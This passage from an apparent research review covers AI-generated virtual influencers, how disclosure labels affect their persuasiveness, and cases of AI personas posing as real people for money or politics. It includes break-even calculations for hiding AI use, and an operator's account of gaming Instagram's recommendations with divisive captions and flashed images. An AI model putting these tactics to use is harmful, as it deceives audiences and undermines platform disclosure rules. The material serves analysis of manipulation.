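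The experiments that compare types of character are better evidence. Their individual results conflict, but when Looi and colleagues pooled 29 of them, with 6,497 participants, human-like virtual influencers were generally more persuasive than anime-like ones. Chu and colleagues also found that human-like characters did better on perceptions of the influencer and behavioural intentions, but they found no difference on other outcomes.

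### Does a large following help?

Chu and colleagues found that virtual influencers were less persuasive than human ones when their follower counts were low or hidden, but that the difference was negligible when the counts were high. Nguyen and Wu found that follower count had no significant effect, and they suggest that brands choose smaller, more credible virtual influencers over those with millions of followers.

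These results are compatible because the two teams asked different questions. Chu and colleagues asked whether the gap between human and virtual influencers changes with follower count. Nguyen and Wu, who had no human influencers in their data, asked whether ratings such as credibility are more closely linked to purchase intention for virtual influencers with large followings. The correlation between credibility and purchase intention was 0.69 for virtual influencers with more than 100,000 followers and 0.52 for the rest, but the difference was not significant.

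That test can't show whether popular virtual influencers sell more. If a large following made everyone one point more willing to buy, the correlation between credibility and purchase intention could still be the same for large and small accounts, and the test would show no effect. Nguyen and Wu's analysis therefore doesn't support their statement that the number of followers does not affect purchase intention.

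Nguyen and Wu's test was also weak. Only six to eight studies of each relationship involved large accounts. They also counted studies that did not use a particular virtual influencer as small-account studies, even though those studies had no follower numbers.

Chu and colleagues' result is more relevant to an advertiser choosing between a human and a virtual influencer, but it relies on comparing different experiments. The experiments with high follower counts may have used established characters such as Miquela, with better artwork and a familiar name. To isolate the effect of follower count, researchers would have to show people the same character with different counts.

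If the follower count itself does matter, operators can fake it. At the price Leggett and colleagues reported, an operator could buy 100,000 fake followers for an unknown persona for about $3,000. The platform might remove them, but someone seeing the profile for the first time would have little way of knowing they were fake.

### Engagement on real accounts

People who respond to posts on real accounts don't know that researchers will study their behaviour. The largest comparison of real accounts described here covered 77 virtual influencers in beauty, fashion and lifestyle, and 347 human influencers with similar follower counts and demographics. Together they published 99,680 posts in English on Instagram between January 2020 and January 2022. The researchers measured engagement as the total likes and comments on each post divided by the account's number of followers.

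Human influencers averaged about 5.5 likes and comments per 100 followers, about 40% more than virtual influencers, who averaged about 3.9 (*d* ≈ 0.35). Human influencers had more engagement even though novelty should have helped virtual ones in those years, before cheap image generators made them common.

The averages leave out 31 accounts with exceptionally high engagement. This stops a few accounts from dominating the result, but the comparison then describes ordinary influencers better than it describes the rare hits advertisers hope for.

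The gap did not vary significantly with follower count, so these data do not confirm Chu and colleagues' finding that it disappears for popular accounts. They don't refute it either, because with 77 virtual influencers spread across four size groups, the researchers could easily have missed a difference. For human and virtual influencers together, engagement was highest among accounts with at least a million followers, at 6.7 per 100, and lowest among those with between 100,000 and a million, at 3.8.

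Some of the human advantage may come from what the influencers posted about. The virtual influencers often wrote about being virtual and about digital art, while the human ones thanked people, announced new content and shared affiliate links. Followers who ignored a post about computer graphics might also have ignored it if a human had posted it.

More engagement also doesn't necessarily mean more sales. Moji Barari and colleagues found that human influencers with small and medium followings were better at generating engagement, while those with large followings had more effect on purchase intention. An advertiser who wants sales could therefore choose the wrong influencer by comparing likes per follower.

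### Practical products and pleasurable ones

Marketing researchers distinguish utilitarian products, which people buy for practical reasons, from hedonic products, which they buy for pleasure. Belanche, Casaló and Flavián report an experiment on this distinction in the special issue of the *Journal of Business Research*. According to Audrezet and colleagues, people's intentions to follow a recommendation did not differ significantly overall between virtual and human influencers. But people found virtual influencers more useful for utilitarian products. They identified more with human influencers, which made human influencers more effective for hedonic products.

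*Effects of Product Type on Persuasion Mechanisms of Human and Virtual Influencers* (Rejón-Guardia, Palomas-Gómez and Molinillo, 2026) tested the idea on 1,681 people approached in public places in Spain. Each person saw an Instagram promotion for either a nutritional supplement (the utilitarian product) or a cosmetic cream (the hedonic one). The influencer was either virtual (Miquela or Bermuda) or a human celebrity (Rosalía or Aitana, who is not the virtual influencer Aitana López).

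People identified more with the human celebrities whichever product they saw. They also felt closer to the celebrities, and this difference was larger for the cream than for the supplement. The result fits Belanche and colleagues' account of hedonic products, but fame could explain much of the human advantage. Rosalía had 27.6 million followers and the human Aitana 4 million, compared with 2.5 million for Miquela and 224,000 for Bermuda. Many participants had probably known of the two celebrities for years.

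Rejón-Guardia and colleagues also conclude that people see virtual influencers as more objective, and that this helps them promote utilitarian products. The explanation is plausible, given the evidence on the machine heuristic, but their experiment did not test it. Their questionnaire covered identification, parasocial relationships, brand credibility and intentions, but not objectivity.

Nguyen and Wu looked for a similar pattern across studies. The correlation between a virtual influencer's human-likeness and purchase intention was 0.81 for hedonic products and 0.46 for utilitarian ones, but this difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests they ran. They ran 44 tests on follower count, product type, age, culture and national AI readiness, and none remained significant after the correction. Before it, three passed the usual 5% threshold, and about two would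 be expected to pass by chance even if none of these factors mattered.

The distinction between utilitarian and hedonic products may also be too crude. Zhou and colleagues found that a virtual influencer's disadvantage depended on which sense the claim appealed to, even for the same restaurant. Human influencers may do better with hedonic products mainly because advertisements for those products more often describe tastes, smells and textures.

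In another experiment in the special issue, Meng and colleagues found an advantage for virtual influencers that did not depend on people liking them. They compared self-improvement products, such as fitness courses and functional drinks, with more comfortable alternatives. People who saw a virtual influencer preferred the self-improvement products more strongly than people who saw a human one. The researchers attribute this to people feeling threatened by virtual influencers and wanting to improve themselves in response. The effect depended on whether people saw the influencer as a competitor or a partner. The result may help explain how virtual influencers can do worse on attitudes and still do well on intentions.

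Endorsements matter for a brand's reputation as well as its immediate sales. In an analysis of social media posts and four experiments, Song and colleagues found that people considered a brand less authentic when a virtual influencer endorsed it. The effect was weaker if the character had visible imperfections, and it reversed if the endorser promoted several brands. Human influencers may lose more by endorsing many brands because people expect them to have real preferences.

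A virtual influencer can be the safer choice when something goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that people were more forgiving of a service failure by a virtual influencer than by a human one, because they attributed less of a mind to it and held it less responsible. This is convenient for operators. If the character is scripted, the people who wrote or approved what it did are responsible for the mistake, but the audience doesn't see them.

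### How close the evidence comes to a sale

Evidence on actual sales is scarce. Chu and colleagues' meta-analysis includes some behaviour, but behaviour in an experiment can fall far short of a purchase, as with the clicks in Zhou and colleagues' headphone test. WhatsApp Business's figures for the AI version of Lu cover purchases but include no human influencer for comparison. Most of the research relies on what participants say they would do. One exception is a field experiment on disclosure that involved 1.8 million people.

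Researchers can sometimes get sales data. A review by Moji Barari and colleagues includes a study by Gu, Zhang and Kannan of how different mixes of influencers affected product sales in livestreams. But comparing sales in an experiment takes far more people than comparing ratings. Suppose one viewer in 100 buys after seeing a human influencer, and 20% fewer buy after seeing a virtual one. A researcher would need about 35,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. About 400 per group would be enough to detect a small difference in ratings (*d* = 0.2).

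Researchers can use stated intentions to compare the two types of influencer only if people overstate their intentions by the same amount for both. Someone might enjoy a virtual influencer's advertisement and rate it highly, then hesitate to spend money on its advice. Another person might give a low rating because taking advice from a cartoon seems silly, but pick the familiar brand in a shop a month later.

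*Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2025), which covers influencer marketing in general, found that the factors that most affect purchase intention differ from those that most affect purchases. The pleasure people got from a post had one of the stronger effects on purchase intention, while the way the influencer communicated had one of the strongest effects on purchase behaviour. If the same is true of virtual influencers, a character that does well in a questionnaire about purchase intention might do less well at selling products.

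### Who took part, and which results appeared

The participants in these studies are often young, so the results may not apply to older people. Stein and colleagues relied mostly on students, as did Chock's team. Rejón-Guardia and colleagues recruited from the public, but their participants were 26 on average and had to know of at least one virtual influencer already. Nguyen and Wu found some evidence that credibility matters more to older consumers, but it was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

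Most experiments also show each person one influencer only once. A real follower may see a character hundreds of times, and the month-long Dutch study is a rare attempt to imitate that repeated exposure. Seeing a character often could strengthen attachment and make it more persuasive, or it could make the character's limitations more obvious. Single-exposure experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

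Novelty probably makes people respond more favourably to virtual influencers at first, as Stein and colleagues suspected it did for CodeMiko. In four experiments by Franke and Groeppel-Klein, people found cartoon-like virtual influencers more novel than human-like ones, but only if they knew little about virtual influencers.

The published studies may also be unrepresentative. A researcher who finds no difference between two influencers may struggle to publish the result, or may test other products and audiences until a difference appears. The editors of the *Journal of Business Research* special issue accepted 16 of 60 submissions, and describe six of the 16 as exploring the potential benefits of virtual influencers and when brands should prefer them. Studies designed to find conditions that favour virtual influencers will make them look more effective than studies of typical advertisements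 would.

Nguyen and Wu tested for selective publication by checking whether smaller, less precise studies reported systematically different correlations, which would suggest that small studies with unwelcome results had gone unpublished. They found no significant sign of this, but the studies varied so much that the test would have been unlikely to detect it. They then used the same method to estimate the correlation that a perfectly precise study would find between human-likeness and purchase intention. The estimate was 0.75, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.96, which includes both no relationship and a nearly perfect one.

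## What changes when the audience is told the persona is artificial?

Researchers who compare a virtual influencer with a human one often measure the effect of the character together with the effect of knowing it is artificial. They can separate the two by showing people the same character with and without a label saying it is artificial. In most studies that do this, people respond less favourably to the labelled version. In the largest, the drop was greatest for lifelike characters, so their operators have the strongest reason not to use a label.

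### What the two labels tell people

Identity disclosure means telling the audience that a persona is artificial, while sponsorship disclosure means telling them that someone has paid for a post. Both can apply to the same post, as when Miquela's operator adds #ad to a picture of the character, whose profile already describes it as a robot.

Researchers who study either label often start from the Persuasion Knowledge Model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. People learn over time how advertisers and sales staff work, and they use this persuasion knowledge when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. They may discount the claim, look for a hidden motive or conclude that the offer is fair. They also use what the model calls agent knowledge, their beliefs about whoever is speaking.

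A sponsorship label reveals a motive, so it should work mainly through persuasion knowledge, or what people know about attempts to persuade them. Agent knowledge, or what they know about the speaker, should matter more when a label discloses what the speaker is. Bui (2025), in *Examining the effect of AI advertising involvement disclosure on advertising value*, argues that a label about AI can make people both more alert to persuasion and less confident in the source.

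Bui tested the effect of disclosure on 358 people, using an advertisement for an invented brand of trainers. ChatGPT wrote the text and an image generator made the picture. People who learned that AI had made the advertisement found it less valuable and were less willing to buy the shoes, partly because they found the advertisement less credible. The effect was weaker among people with a favourable attitude to AI. But the advertisement had no character in it, and people may react differently when they learn that someone they thought of as a friend is artificial.

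### The experiment on 1.8 million consumers

Meixian Wang, Jaehwuen Jung and Ravi Bapna tested the label on virtual influencers themselves in *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* (2025). They ran a randomised field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers, varying how human the virtual influencer looked and whether the audience learned that it was AI. They then counted responses such as link clicks and video plays of at least three seconds.

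Influencers that looked more human got more engagement. Disclosing that the influencers were artificial reduced link clicks by more than 20% and three-second plays by more than 6%, and the drops were largest for the highly realistic influencers.

The fall in clicks is probably not due to chance. Even if Wang, Jung and Bapna had split their consumers into six groups, each would have had about 300,000 people, far more than needed to detect a 20% drop in a rare response.

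The two figures also suggest that the label did more than make people scroll past. Suppose that clicks fell by exactly 20% and plays by exactly 6%, and that everyone who clicked had first watched for three seconds. The number of clicks per play would then have fallen by about 15%:

1 − (0.80 / 0.94) ≈ 0.15

Some people would have started watching and then decided not to follow the link. Sales would not necessarily fall by the same proportion, because the label may mainly put off people who were curious about an attractive face and would never have bought anything.

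To find out why engagement fell, the team ran a separate online experiment and concluded that disclosure violated people's expectations and caused negative feelings. People expect a lifelike face to belong to a real person, and the label contradicts that. They don't expect it of a cartoon, which would explain why realistic characters lost more engagement. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested different people from the consumers whose clicks fell.

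The researchers also found that the pattern reversed among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before. For them, a highly realistic influencer with a label produced more engagement than a less human-looking one. This compares realistic characters with less realistic ones, so it doesn't show that adding a label to the same character raises engagement.

The negative effect of disclosure may disappear as virtual influencers become familiar, but followers' reactions can't confirm this, because people who choose to follow virtual influencers may have liked lifelike characters from the start. To test it, researchers would have to give randomly chosen newcomers some experience of virtual influencers and then show them the disclosure label.

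Wang's *CV* (2025) lists another large field experiment, still in progress in July 2025, on personalisation, privacy and identity disclosure with hyper-realistic AI agents. Its results should be more relevant to AI-run personas, which can adapt what they say to each person.

### Trust in the brand

An operator may accept fewer clicks if disclosure doesn't harm the brand's reputation. *Are they humans or are they robots?* (Muniz, Stewart and Magalhães, 2024) examined whether disclosure also reduces trust in the brand, using three small experiments: two in the United States, with 75 and 101 people, and one in Brazil, with 83. Each participant judged a virtual influencer both with and without being told it wasn't human.

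Disclosure made the influencer seem less human, which reduced its credibility and, in turn, trust in the brand. Brazilian participants also found the influencer less human after disclosure, but there was no evidence that this reduced their trust in the brand.

This design needs fewer participants than one with separate groups because it compares two ratings from each person. It also makes the purpose of the study easy to guess. Someone who rates an influencer, learns that it is artificial and then rates it again may feel that their answers are supposed to change. The rating without the information also has to come first, because people can't forget what they have just been told. The experiments therefore resemble cases where people learn that an influencer is artificial after forming an opinion of it, more than cases where the account was labeled from the start.

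Muniz and colleagues suggest that culture may explain the Brazilian result. Familiarity is another possibility, since Brazilians have had more than 20 years to get used to Lu, the artificial face of Magazine Luiza. But 83 people are too few to establish that Brazilians differ from Americans, so the apparent difference may not be real.

### Large labels, small labels and effort

Operators can also choose how visible to make a label. *Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025) describes two experiments with American women aged 18 to 34 who used Instagram. In the first, 245 women saw a virtual influencer with a prominent label, one with a subtle label, or a human influencer. The second experiment, with 429 women, also tested whether a digital product suited a virtual influencer better than a physical product did.

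Across the two experiments, women found the influencer with the prominent label less credible than the one with the subtle label or the human. Comparisons between the subtly labeled influencer and the human gave mixed results. Lower credibility was associated with a worse opinion of the brand and a lower intention to buy. These effects did not depend on whether the product was digital.

The researchers point out that a subtle label does less damage to an advertisement. One likely reason is that fewer people notice or understand it. If so, the operator saves money by failing to inform the audience. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, an investigation of AI images in social media search results, found that TikTok creators often put their disclosures in a long list of hashtags, where users don't immediately see them.

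In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content. They also ran a series of experiments, eight in the later version of the study. Disclosure reduced engagement in both. Other changes on TikTok could have affected the before-and-after comparison, but not the experiments.

*Made with AI* attributes the fall to a weaker parasocial connection with the creator, not to concern about manipulation. Carney and colleagues trace the weaker connection partly to a belief that the creator had put in less effort, and found that labels suggesting more effort reduced the loss. The operator of a virtual influencer could presumably use this by mentioning the artists who draw it.

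This seems to conflict with the month-long Dutch experiment, in which young women became as attached to a supposedly AI-generated influencer as to a human one. But the Dutch participants saw new posts every day, and a label may weaken the first impression and then matter less as a follower gets to know the character. Also, many TikTok creators are real people, and their followers may resent someone they admire for taking a shortcut. An invented character has no such person behind it, although its artists can still seem lazy.

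### Telling people that a post is an advertisement

*Sponsorship Disclosure in Virtual Influencer Marketing* (Looi, Kim and E, 2025) reports conflicting results on sponsorship labels. In an analysis of 20,411 comments on sponsored posts and 27,736 on other posts, comments were more positive when a post disclosed sponsorship. But in an online experiment with 159 people, those who saw a post without sponsorship were more inclined to form a parasocial bond with the influencer and to engage with the post.

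The two results are compatible. Some people who disliked the advertisement may have moved on without commenting, and sponsored posts can look better because a fashion house has paid for the clothes and photography. The experiment is better evidence of what the label itself does, although it measured what people said they were likely to do.

According to the Advertising Research Foundation's summary, *When Virtual Influencers Disclose Sponsorships* (2025), all the comments were on one account, Miquela's. Many users were unsure whether Miquela was human, even though the character had "confessed" to being a robot years earlier and its profile called it one. People who see a single post in their feed may never open the profile, so an operator can disclose there that a persona is artificial and still leave much of the audience unaware.

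Posts without sponsorship got a better response, as the Persuasion Knowledge Model would predict, although ARF also describes the experiment as contradicting the model for this reason. The experiment does challenge the model, because Looi, Kim and E could not show that persuasion knowledge caused the difference. But with 159 participants, they could easily have missed a modest effect of that kind, so the result does not refute the model.

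Sponsorship labels may also remove the benefit of a human appearance. In two experiments reported in *Novelty vs. trust in virtual influencers* (2025), when posts did not disclose sponsorship, human-like virtual influencers produced more engagement and higher purchase intentions than anime-like ones because people trusted them more. With disclosure, this advantage disappeared, and the novelty of the anime-like characters began to help them. The effect of the label also depended on whether the influencer had a very large or a small following.

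A human-like character seems to lose an advantage when its audience learns that it is artificial or that someone is paying for its opinion. The reasons may differ, since payment gives people a reason to doubt any endorser, while being labeled artificial upsets expectations that only a lifelike character creates.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Some studies find much smaller effects. *A Trend or is the Future of Influencer Marketing Virtual?*, a master's thesis (Wolff, 2022), found that sponsorship disclosure had no direct effect on purchase intention, trust in the brand or engagement. Whether the influencer was virtual or human had no direct effect either.

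In *Can virtual, CGI-generated, influencers help sell products on Instagram?*, Phua, Evans and colleagues (2025) varied the influencer's realism and disclosure in an advertisement. Realism affected how credible people found the brand, what they thought of it, and whether they intended to buy the product or recommend it online. The effect of disclosure depended on how realistic the influencer was. An experiment that averaged results across realistic and unrealistic characters could therefore find little effect of disclosure even if disclosure had a large effect for some of them.

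Liu, Qi and Xiao (2026) analysed 1,793 Instagram endorsement posts by virtual influencers in *Disclosure but Not Disruption*. They distinguish search products, which buyers can assess in advance from facts such as a phone's battery life, from experience products, which people have to try. Informational advertisements, which give facts, got more engagement for search products. Transformational advertisements, which evoke what it is like to use something, got more engagement for experience products. Disclosing that the influencer was AI weakened the benefit of matching the advertisement to the product but did not remove it.

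Liu and colleagues conclude that companies should worry more about the match than about disclosure. Their analysis supports the narrower claim that a matched advertisement can still get more engagement than a mismatched one after disclosure, even if disclosure lowers engagement with both. The researchers compared posts from the same account to allow for lasting differences between influencers, but operators chose which posts to label and may have picked those they expected to do well anyway.

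Sample size accounts for some of the difference between these studies and the one on 1.8 million consumers. The studies also differ in how much people learn from the label. People can already see that an obvious cartoon is artificial, and regular followers of virtual influencers may have guessed already. The label should have the largest effect on people who mistook a lifelike character for a real person. This would explain the results of the field experiment and the dependence on realism that Phua and colleagues found. It may also help explain why Chock's students rated Lucy and Rozy as *more* authentic with a virtual label. The students read the description along with the pictures, so they had little time to form the belief that the characters were real people.

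Disclosure can also help people recognise an AI influencer without protecting their well-being. In *Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI-influencer recognition and well-being* (2026), young adults saw AI-generated influencers with or without a disclosure, and some also received a short lesson on the subject. Both the disclosure and the lesson helped them recognise the influencers as AI, but recognition did not stop them from comparing themselves with the influencers in ways associated with lower well-being.

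### Why an operator might hide

If labels reduce engagement, an operator has to weigh that loss against the risk of being caught without a label. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this choice for creators on a platform that requires labels on AI-generated content. A simplified version of the model leaves out fines, production costs and the platform's commission.

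Suppose that a post is worth *v* to the operator when nobody labels it as AI. With a label, it is worth *f·v*, where *f* is the share of its value that survives the audience's dislike of AI. If the operator hides the use of AI, the post keeps its full value unless the platform detects it, which happens with probability *p*. A detected post is worth only *k·f·v*. The extra factor *k*, which is less than 1, represents the trust that the operator loses by concealing the truth. The expected values are:

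Disclose: *f·v*

Hide: (1 − *p*)·*v* + *p·k·f·v*

Hiding pays when the second value is larger than the first. The value *v* cancels out, leaving:

*p* < (1 − *f*) / (1 − *k·f*)

In the model, *f* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5. At that average, with *v* = 1 and *k* = 0.6, an honest operator gets 0.5. An operator who hides gets 1 if the platform misses the post and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it detects the post. Hiding therefore yields more than honesty until the platform catches about 71% of concealed posts (0.5 / 0.7). Even if detection removed all of a post's value (*k* = 0), hiding would yield more up to a detection rate of 50%.

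In their charts, Wu and colleagues set *k* at 0.8 and the detection rate at 60%. These values are illustrative, and nobody measured them on real influencers. They put the break-even point for a creator with *f* = 0.5 at about 83%, so without a fine that creator would hide.

When detection is rare, a fine has to be large to remove the incentive to hide that the persona is artificial. With *f* = 0.5, *k* = 0.6 and a 30% chance of detection, hiding is worth 0.79 on average, 0.29 more than disclosing. Since the operator pays the fine only 30% of the time, it would have to be about 0.97 to cancel that gain, almost the full value of the post.

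In the full model, the platform sets the fine to maximise its own profit. It gains from requiring disclosure only when the quality of AI content and the savings from using it are both moderate. Once AI content is good enough, the most profitable fine is zero, because labels and penalties reduce the value of posts on which the platform earns a commission. Better detection also reduces its profit at that stage. A legal duty to disclose could change these incentives, but the model gives little reason to expect platforms to enforce their own rules strictly against popular personas.

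### How realistic is the model?

The field experiment gives a rough check on *f*. If the value of a post depends on link clicks, a 20% fall means that *f* is 0.8. If it depends on three-second plays, a 6% fall gives 0.94. Both are well above the model's average of 0.5. With *k* still at 0.6, the break-even points are:

| Share of value that survives the label (*f*) | Hiding pays if the detection rate is below |
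|---|---|
| 0.20 | 91% |
| 0.50 | 71% |
| 0.80 (link clicks) | 38% |
| 0.94 (three-second plays) | 14% |

With the measured losses, an average operator therefore has much less reason to hide than in the standard example. But Wang, Jung and Bapna found falls of *more than* 20% and 6%, and the falls were larger for highly realistic characters, whose operators would have a lower *f* and a higher break-even point. The model also excludes cases where a label makes a post more valuable. An audience that shares the preference of Chock's students would be such a case, and an operator with that audience would gain nothing by hiding.

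Detection may be much less reliable than Wu and colleagues assume. They consider only systems that are right more than half the time. AI Forensics examined top search results on Instagram and found 13 posts with AI-generated images, of which only three (23%) had a label. Creators may have added some of those labels, so the platform's detection rate among creators who tried to hide could have been even lower. The sample is very small, but if the true rate is near 23%, hiding is the better choice for an operator who cares about clicks, even with *f* at 0.8.

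Treating disclosure as a yes-or-no choice is also too simple, because an operator can meet the platform's requirements with a faint label placed where few people will see it and keep most of the post's value. In the model's terms, a subtle label has a higher *f* than a prominent one. Requiring a label without specifying its size or position would encourage operators to use the least visible one.

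*k* is the hardest to check, because none of these experiments measured how people treat an operator after catching it in a lie. Miquela's exposure did no obvious lasting harm, but Brud staged it, and a persona that a journalist exposes while it is recommending a medicine might fare much worse.

Finally, each creator in the model publishes only one post, whereas a virtual influencer may publish for years and permanently lose its followers' trust. Suppose every post carries a 1% risk of exposure, after which that post and all later ones are worth 0.3 each. Over 100 posts, an operator who hides that the persona is artificial can expect a total value of about 74, compared with 50 for one who discloses it. Over 1,000 posts, the totals are about 369 for hiding and 500 for disclosing. The two strategies break even at roughly 330 posts.

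On these assumptions, disclosure suits a company that wants a character to last, such as Magazine Luiza with Lu. An operator who needs a persona for a few months is better off hiding that it is artificial, especially since cheap image generators make it easy to replace an exposed persona with a new one.

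## What happened when AI-generated personas posed as real people?

Since 2024, journalists and researchers have exposed hundreds of accounts whose operators passed off an invented person as real. One persona gained more than a million followers in about four months, and people sent money to several of them. The investigators rarely found out who ran the accounts, and none measured whether a persona had changed anyone's mind about politics.

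### The older method: stolen photographs

Before image generators could keep a face consistent, operators who wanted a believable persona usually stole photographs of a real person. In 2024 the Centre for Information Resilience, an investigations group, and CNN identified 56 accounts on X that pushed pro-Trump content before that year's US election. Seventeen of them used photographs of European fashion and beauty influencers, as Strick reported in *Unmasking the fake MAGA accounts*. The operators had edited Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again" (MAGA), onto the women's hats and T-shirts in some pictures. The "Eva" account, which had more than 8,000 followers, used photographs of a Danish influencer. The edit to her cap was detectable because the lettering read normally in a selfie that should have reversed it.

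The accounts grew by ordinary marketing methods, such as asking for likes and reposts and publishing "Trump trains", lists of usernames for supporters to follow. At least 15 had a blue tick, which by then came with a paid subscription to X. One post asking unvaccinated people to reply got more than 900,000 views. Some accounts accused others of stealing "their" photographs. Strick could not tell whether the operators wanted votes or money. X did not respond to CNN, but many of the accounts disappeared after a Danish news outlet covered the story.

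An operator who uses a stolen photograph risks the woman in it finding out and complaining. Using an AI-generated face usually avoids this risk, and the operator can also create pictures of the persona with a president.

### Jessica Foster

Jessica Foster was an AI-generated persona presented as a blonde US Army soldier. Her first Instagram video appeared on Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1422*. More than 50 photos and videos followed, and within about four months the account had over a million followers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI*, a syndicated Washington Post investigation, describes images of Foster posing with a fighter jet, meeting Vladimir Putin and Lionel Messi, and walking across a tarmac with Trump on the first day of the US strikes on Iran. The account also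 posted pillow fights and many pictures of feet.

The account did not disclose that its images were AI-generated, but they contained obvious mistakes. The insignia on Foster's uniforms variously suggested a staff sergeant, a graduate of the Army's Ranger school and a one-star general. In one picture Foster addressed a "Border of Peace Conference", apparently a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. The Army told the Post it had no record of Foster. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a group that researches deepfakes, thinks creators add politics and current events to such characters to stand out among the other attractive women online, real and artificial.

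The operator made money by sending followers to other sites. The Instagram profile first linked to OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with makers of pornography, and then to Fanvue, which allows AI models and labels them. Net Influencer cites a Fast Company report that individual posts on the paid account drew tips totalling more than $100. The operator did not answer the Post's questions, so the total income is unknown.

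OnlyFans has given two explanations that are hard to reconcile. It told Silverman and Mantzarlis that the account belonged to a creator whose identity it had verified (*The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving*, 2026). The pictures on the account seemed to show a real woman who kept her face hidden. But OnlyFans told the Post that it had removed the account for breaking its rule that every creator must be a verified human adult. A verified woman may have been selling pictures of her own body under an invented face, in which case subscribers saw a real person, but not the persona they had followed.

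Instagram removed the account shortly after the Post's investigation, according to Politis' *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*. NDTV reported that other accounts then reposted the same images. In March 2026, Silverman and Mantzarlis reported ten undisclosed personas to Meta, including Foster and two invented policewomen. The ten had nearly 3 million followers between them, and all used fake celebrity photographs to draw people towards paid content.

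### An operator who explained his methods

In KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, the creator of a similar persona, Emily Hart, describes how he built an audience. "Sam", a 22-year-old medical student in northern India, says he wanted to earn more than the dollar or so an hour that part-time jobs paid. He had noticed the popularity of an AI-generated blonde soldier who posed with Trump, and he used Google's Gemini to create Emily, a nurse from Buffalo. Her first messages came from older Trump supporters, so Sam gave her guns, beer and views on deportation that he didn't share. He also gave her a MAGA cap and sunglasses, partly because the image generator often made mistakes with hair and eyes.

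Sam says the account took three weeks to reach 1,000 followers, then grew to about 15,000 within another week. Divisive captions got the most engagement. In some videos he also inserted a swimsuit picture for a fraction of a second. Viewers replayed the video four to six times trying to pause on the picture, and Instagram's recommendation system treated the replays as a sign of quality. According to Sam, this raised a typical video's views from 200 or 300 to between 10,000 and 50,000.

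Subscriptions and tips on Fanvue brought in a few thousand dollars within days, according to Sam, who is also the source for the "thousands of dollars" in The Independent's *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer* (2026). A Fanvue feature could generate replies to subscribers automatically, so Emily was partly run by AI. Sam enjoyed the scheme less once men began writing about their loneliness, their marriages and the deaths of relatives. Instagram later banned the account.

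Sam also tried a liberal persona, with dyed red hair and a nose ring, and says it flopped because people recognised it as AI. He concludes that Trump supporters are easier to fool. But he tried only one liberal character, and Ej Dickson, who reported the story for WIRED, found it generic and less developed than Emily. A fair test would show equally convincing personas to supporters of both parties.

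### The 304 TikTok accounts

Foster and Emily Hart each depended mainly on one popular account, but other operators spread the same characters and lines across many. The New York Times began tracking AI-generated pro-Trump posts on TikTok in January 2026 and found at least 304 accounts sharing them, according to its report *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, syndicated in The Star. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all said, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." Their captions were also identical, including a missing space.

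Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. None of the accounts the Times reviewed disclosed that the people in them were AI-generated. The Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University found another dozen accounts across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. Eric Nelson, an analyst at the security firm Alethea, found nine more on YouTube.

The figure of 304 is a count of accounts, not of characters or operators. The same woman in a wheelchair and the same farm girl in braids appeared on several accounts, and some of the accounts followed one another. A few operators could have run most of the accounts. Some operators may also have been testing different looks on different audiences. One account's character changed appearance six times over 37 videos.

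Trump reposted a video in which a platinum-blonde avatar made unfounded claims about California's governor. The avatar had more than 51,000 TikTok followers. It spoke with a heavy foreign accent in its first two posts but had an American accent by the next day.

Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a similar left-leaning network. But the Times had started by tracking pro-Trump posts, so it was more likely to find accounts connected with those. *Fervent and fake*, an AFP report in The Star, mentions anti-Trump AI accounts, but its example is a Facebook page that ridicules Trump with AI-generated scenes and doesn't pretend to belong to an ordinary voter.

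### Cases outside American party politics

*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) found that a network aimed at Canada used video of real influencers on 257 TikTok accounts and 36 Instagram accounts. The operators gave the influencers AI-generated voices and redrew their lips to match. In June 2026 Ashley Hetherington, an American, posted a video about dating as a Christian. An account called Raven looped 21 seconds of it for 200 seconds, while a new voice talked about tariffs and Alberta's referendum.

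The network posted 3,201 videos between 7 August and 4 November 2026, which drew 22.1 million plays. Videos about the trade war between Canada and the United States accounted for 71% of the views. The most-played story, a "48-hour ultimatum" from Trump, was fabricated and drew 5.1 million plays. Steel concludes from the accounts' posting times that the operators were almost certainly outside North America. The only clue to which country they were in is that some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China.

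AI-generated soldiers appeared in videos supporting both sides of the war between the United States and Iran. The BBC first reported on hundreds of AI-generated videos of Iranian women soldiers and pilots cheering on their country's forces, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Iran does not allow women in combat roles. Content mills produced thousands of patriotic Facebook videos of AI-generated American troops, according to Wilkins's *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop* (2026). In a case connected with Singapore, different AI-generated narrators read identical anti-government scripts in at least 40 Chinese-language clips, according to ISPR's *AI deepfake MCs are fooling millions on TikTok with fake news* (2026).

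An operator can also create a persona with just a name and a writing style. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill as saying that legitimate outlets had published some of this work. Readers would then have seen it backed by the outlet's reputation, which a new TikTok account doesn't have.

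### Spam, business or propaganda?

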